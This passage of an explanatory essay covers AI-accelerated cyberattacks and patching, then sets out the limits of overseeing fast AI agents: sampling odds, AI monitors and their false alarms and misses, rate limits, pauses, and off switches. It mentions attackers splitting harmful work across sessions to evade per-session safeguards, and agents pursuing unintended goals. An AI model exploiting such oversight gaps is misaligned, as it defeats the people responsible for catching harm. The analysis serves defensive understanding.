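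Attackers also move quickly once a flaw becomes public. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Among 43 serious, newly exploited flaws, the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days. The median patching time of 87 days is 29 times as long, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different flaws and one is an average while the other is a median.

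AI probably doesn't explain most of this gap. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked involved operational use of AI, and people still chose the targets. Rapid7 concluded that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology allowed. Faster machines worsen an existing problem, since human attackers with ordinary tools can already outpace an organisation that takes three months to install a patch.

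*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that these systems worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

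The rise roughly matches the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI would increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027. There has been at least one exception to the pattern of familiar weaknesses. The Next Web reports that a criminal group used AI to find a previously unknown flaw, and that Google said it had stopped the group's planned mass attack.

Defenders may soon be unable to rely on familiar weaknesses. In December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC called this a significant step up in capability.

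### Can defenders use the same speed?

AI also helps defenders find flaws and write patches. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports figures from Google for all kinds of software. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. But they exploited 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate of exploitation rose by about two thirds.

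These numbers suggest that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws more than their exploitation. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck reached the same conclusion in July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But attackers can also move quickly to exploit a flaw that a defender has discovered. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups did so within a week.

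Writing a patch quickly helps only if organisations also install it quickly. They have reason to be careful, because a patch can break other software. Johnson writes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused recent outages in the US. Attackers can tolerate far more failures than a hospital installing updates can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders therefore can't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

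Google's Francis deSouza predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that developers will eventually use AI to remove flaws as they write software, making it harder to attack than ever. Before then, he expects a critical period in which attackers use AI against software that nobody has fixed yet. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer of their systems to the internet, which would leave fewer systems for attackers to reach before organisations patch them.

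### More work than people can read

Some dangers remain even if each AI works at human speed. A company with 100,000 agents and 1,000 employees has a hundred agents for every person who might check them. Any agent could make a harmful mistake, or pursue a goal its users didn't intend, while employees are checking the others.

Human defenders already face a version of this problem. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security firms can't keep up with the rise in attacks, though others in the industry disagree.

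Fast writing makes oversight harder still. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes as much text as nine or ten people reading continuously can get through. If it runs around the clock, reading all its output would take 28 people working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI already runs the equivalent of about one agent around the clock for every employee, so reading everything would take nearly 30 readers per employee, and careful checking is much slower than reading.

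Reviewers can instead read a random sample. If they read a fraction *s* of an agent's actions and *k* of the actions are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If people review a 1% sample of an agent's actions, they have a 63% chance of noticing a problem that occurs 100 times, but only a 1% chance of noticing one that occurs once. Sampling therefore works well for finding recurring problems but is unlikely to prevent a single disaster. Even when reviewers find a problem, the agent may have acted hours earlier.

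Reviewers also lose sight of how actions fit together when they see only scattered pieces of a large project. Safeguards that check each AI session separately have the same difficulty, and Pogorelec reports that some attackers divided a harmful job among several sessions so that such safeguards would miss it.

### Monitors, rate limits and pauses

Another AI can read everything an agent writes and flag suspicious actions, but people still have to check the ones it flags. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm for one harmless action in a thousand sends people nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, these take about 84 hours to check, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. This is far less work than reading all million actions, but the monitor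 still misses one harmful action a day.

Monitors may also have only an agent's final action to check, because models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same things the agent misses.

Rate limits slow agents to a speed that people can supervise. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each request can approve 120 an hour, however fast the agents are. Applying this limit to everything would waste most of the agents' speed, and companies would be tempted to remove it. The limit makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, sending money or changing who has access to a system. Stock exchanges similarly allow ordinary trades at full speed but block trades at extreme prices.

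A pause gives people time to understand what is happening. The flash crash suggests that a machine has to start the pause, because people may not recognise the danger for several minutes. When an exchange halts trading, though, the traders' programs can keep calculating. Similarly, if an AI company blocks an agent's actions for 15 minutes, a model with a speed ratio of 70 gets 17.5 subjective hours to plan, unless the company also stops the model itself.

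### Is there time to pull the plug?

People who worry less about fast machines point out that language models write one token after another, and that the largest ones need a data centre full of chips, whose owner can see what the models are doing and switch them off. This is a good answer to the scenario in which an AI gets the equivalent of thousands of years to think before anyone reacts. At current speeds, a project that would take a person ten years takes an AI between seven weeks and a year, unless it can divide the work among copies.

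This answer is weaker for shorter tasks. The agent in the Argentine attack took 90 minutes. If a faster service made it 5.6 times as fast, the speedup Cerebras measured for office tasks, the attack would take 16 minutes, about as long as the engineer on call needs to respond. The real speedup might be smaller, because an attacking agent spends some of its time waiting for the computer it is attacking.

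An off switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it. The models that reached real systems during last summer's tests belonged to large companies that could have stopped them at any moment. But attackers often use open models, which they can run on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't switch them off.

In that case, defenders have to notice the attack and disconnect their own systems. The NCSC finds that AI-assisted attacks create a lot of unusual activity and are easy to detect, which gives defenders an advantage for now. The agency warns that this may change if the makers of attack tools put more effort into stealth.
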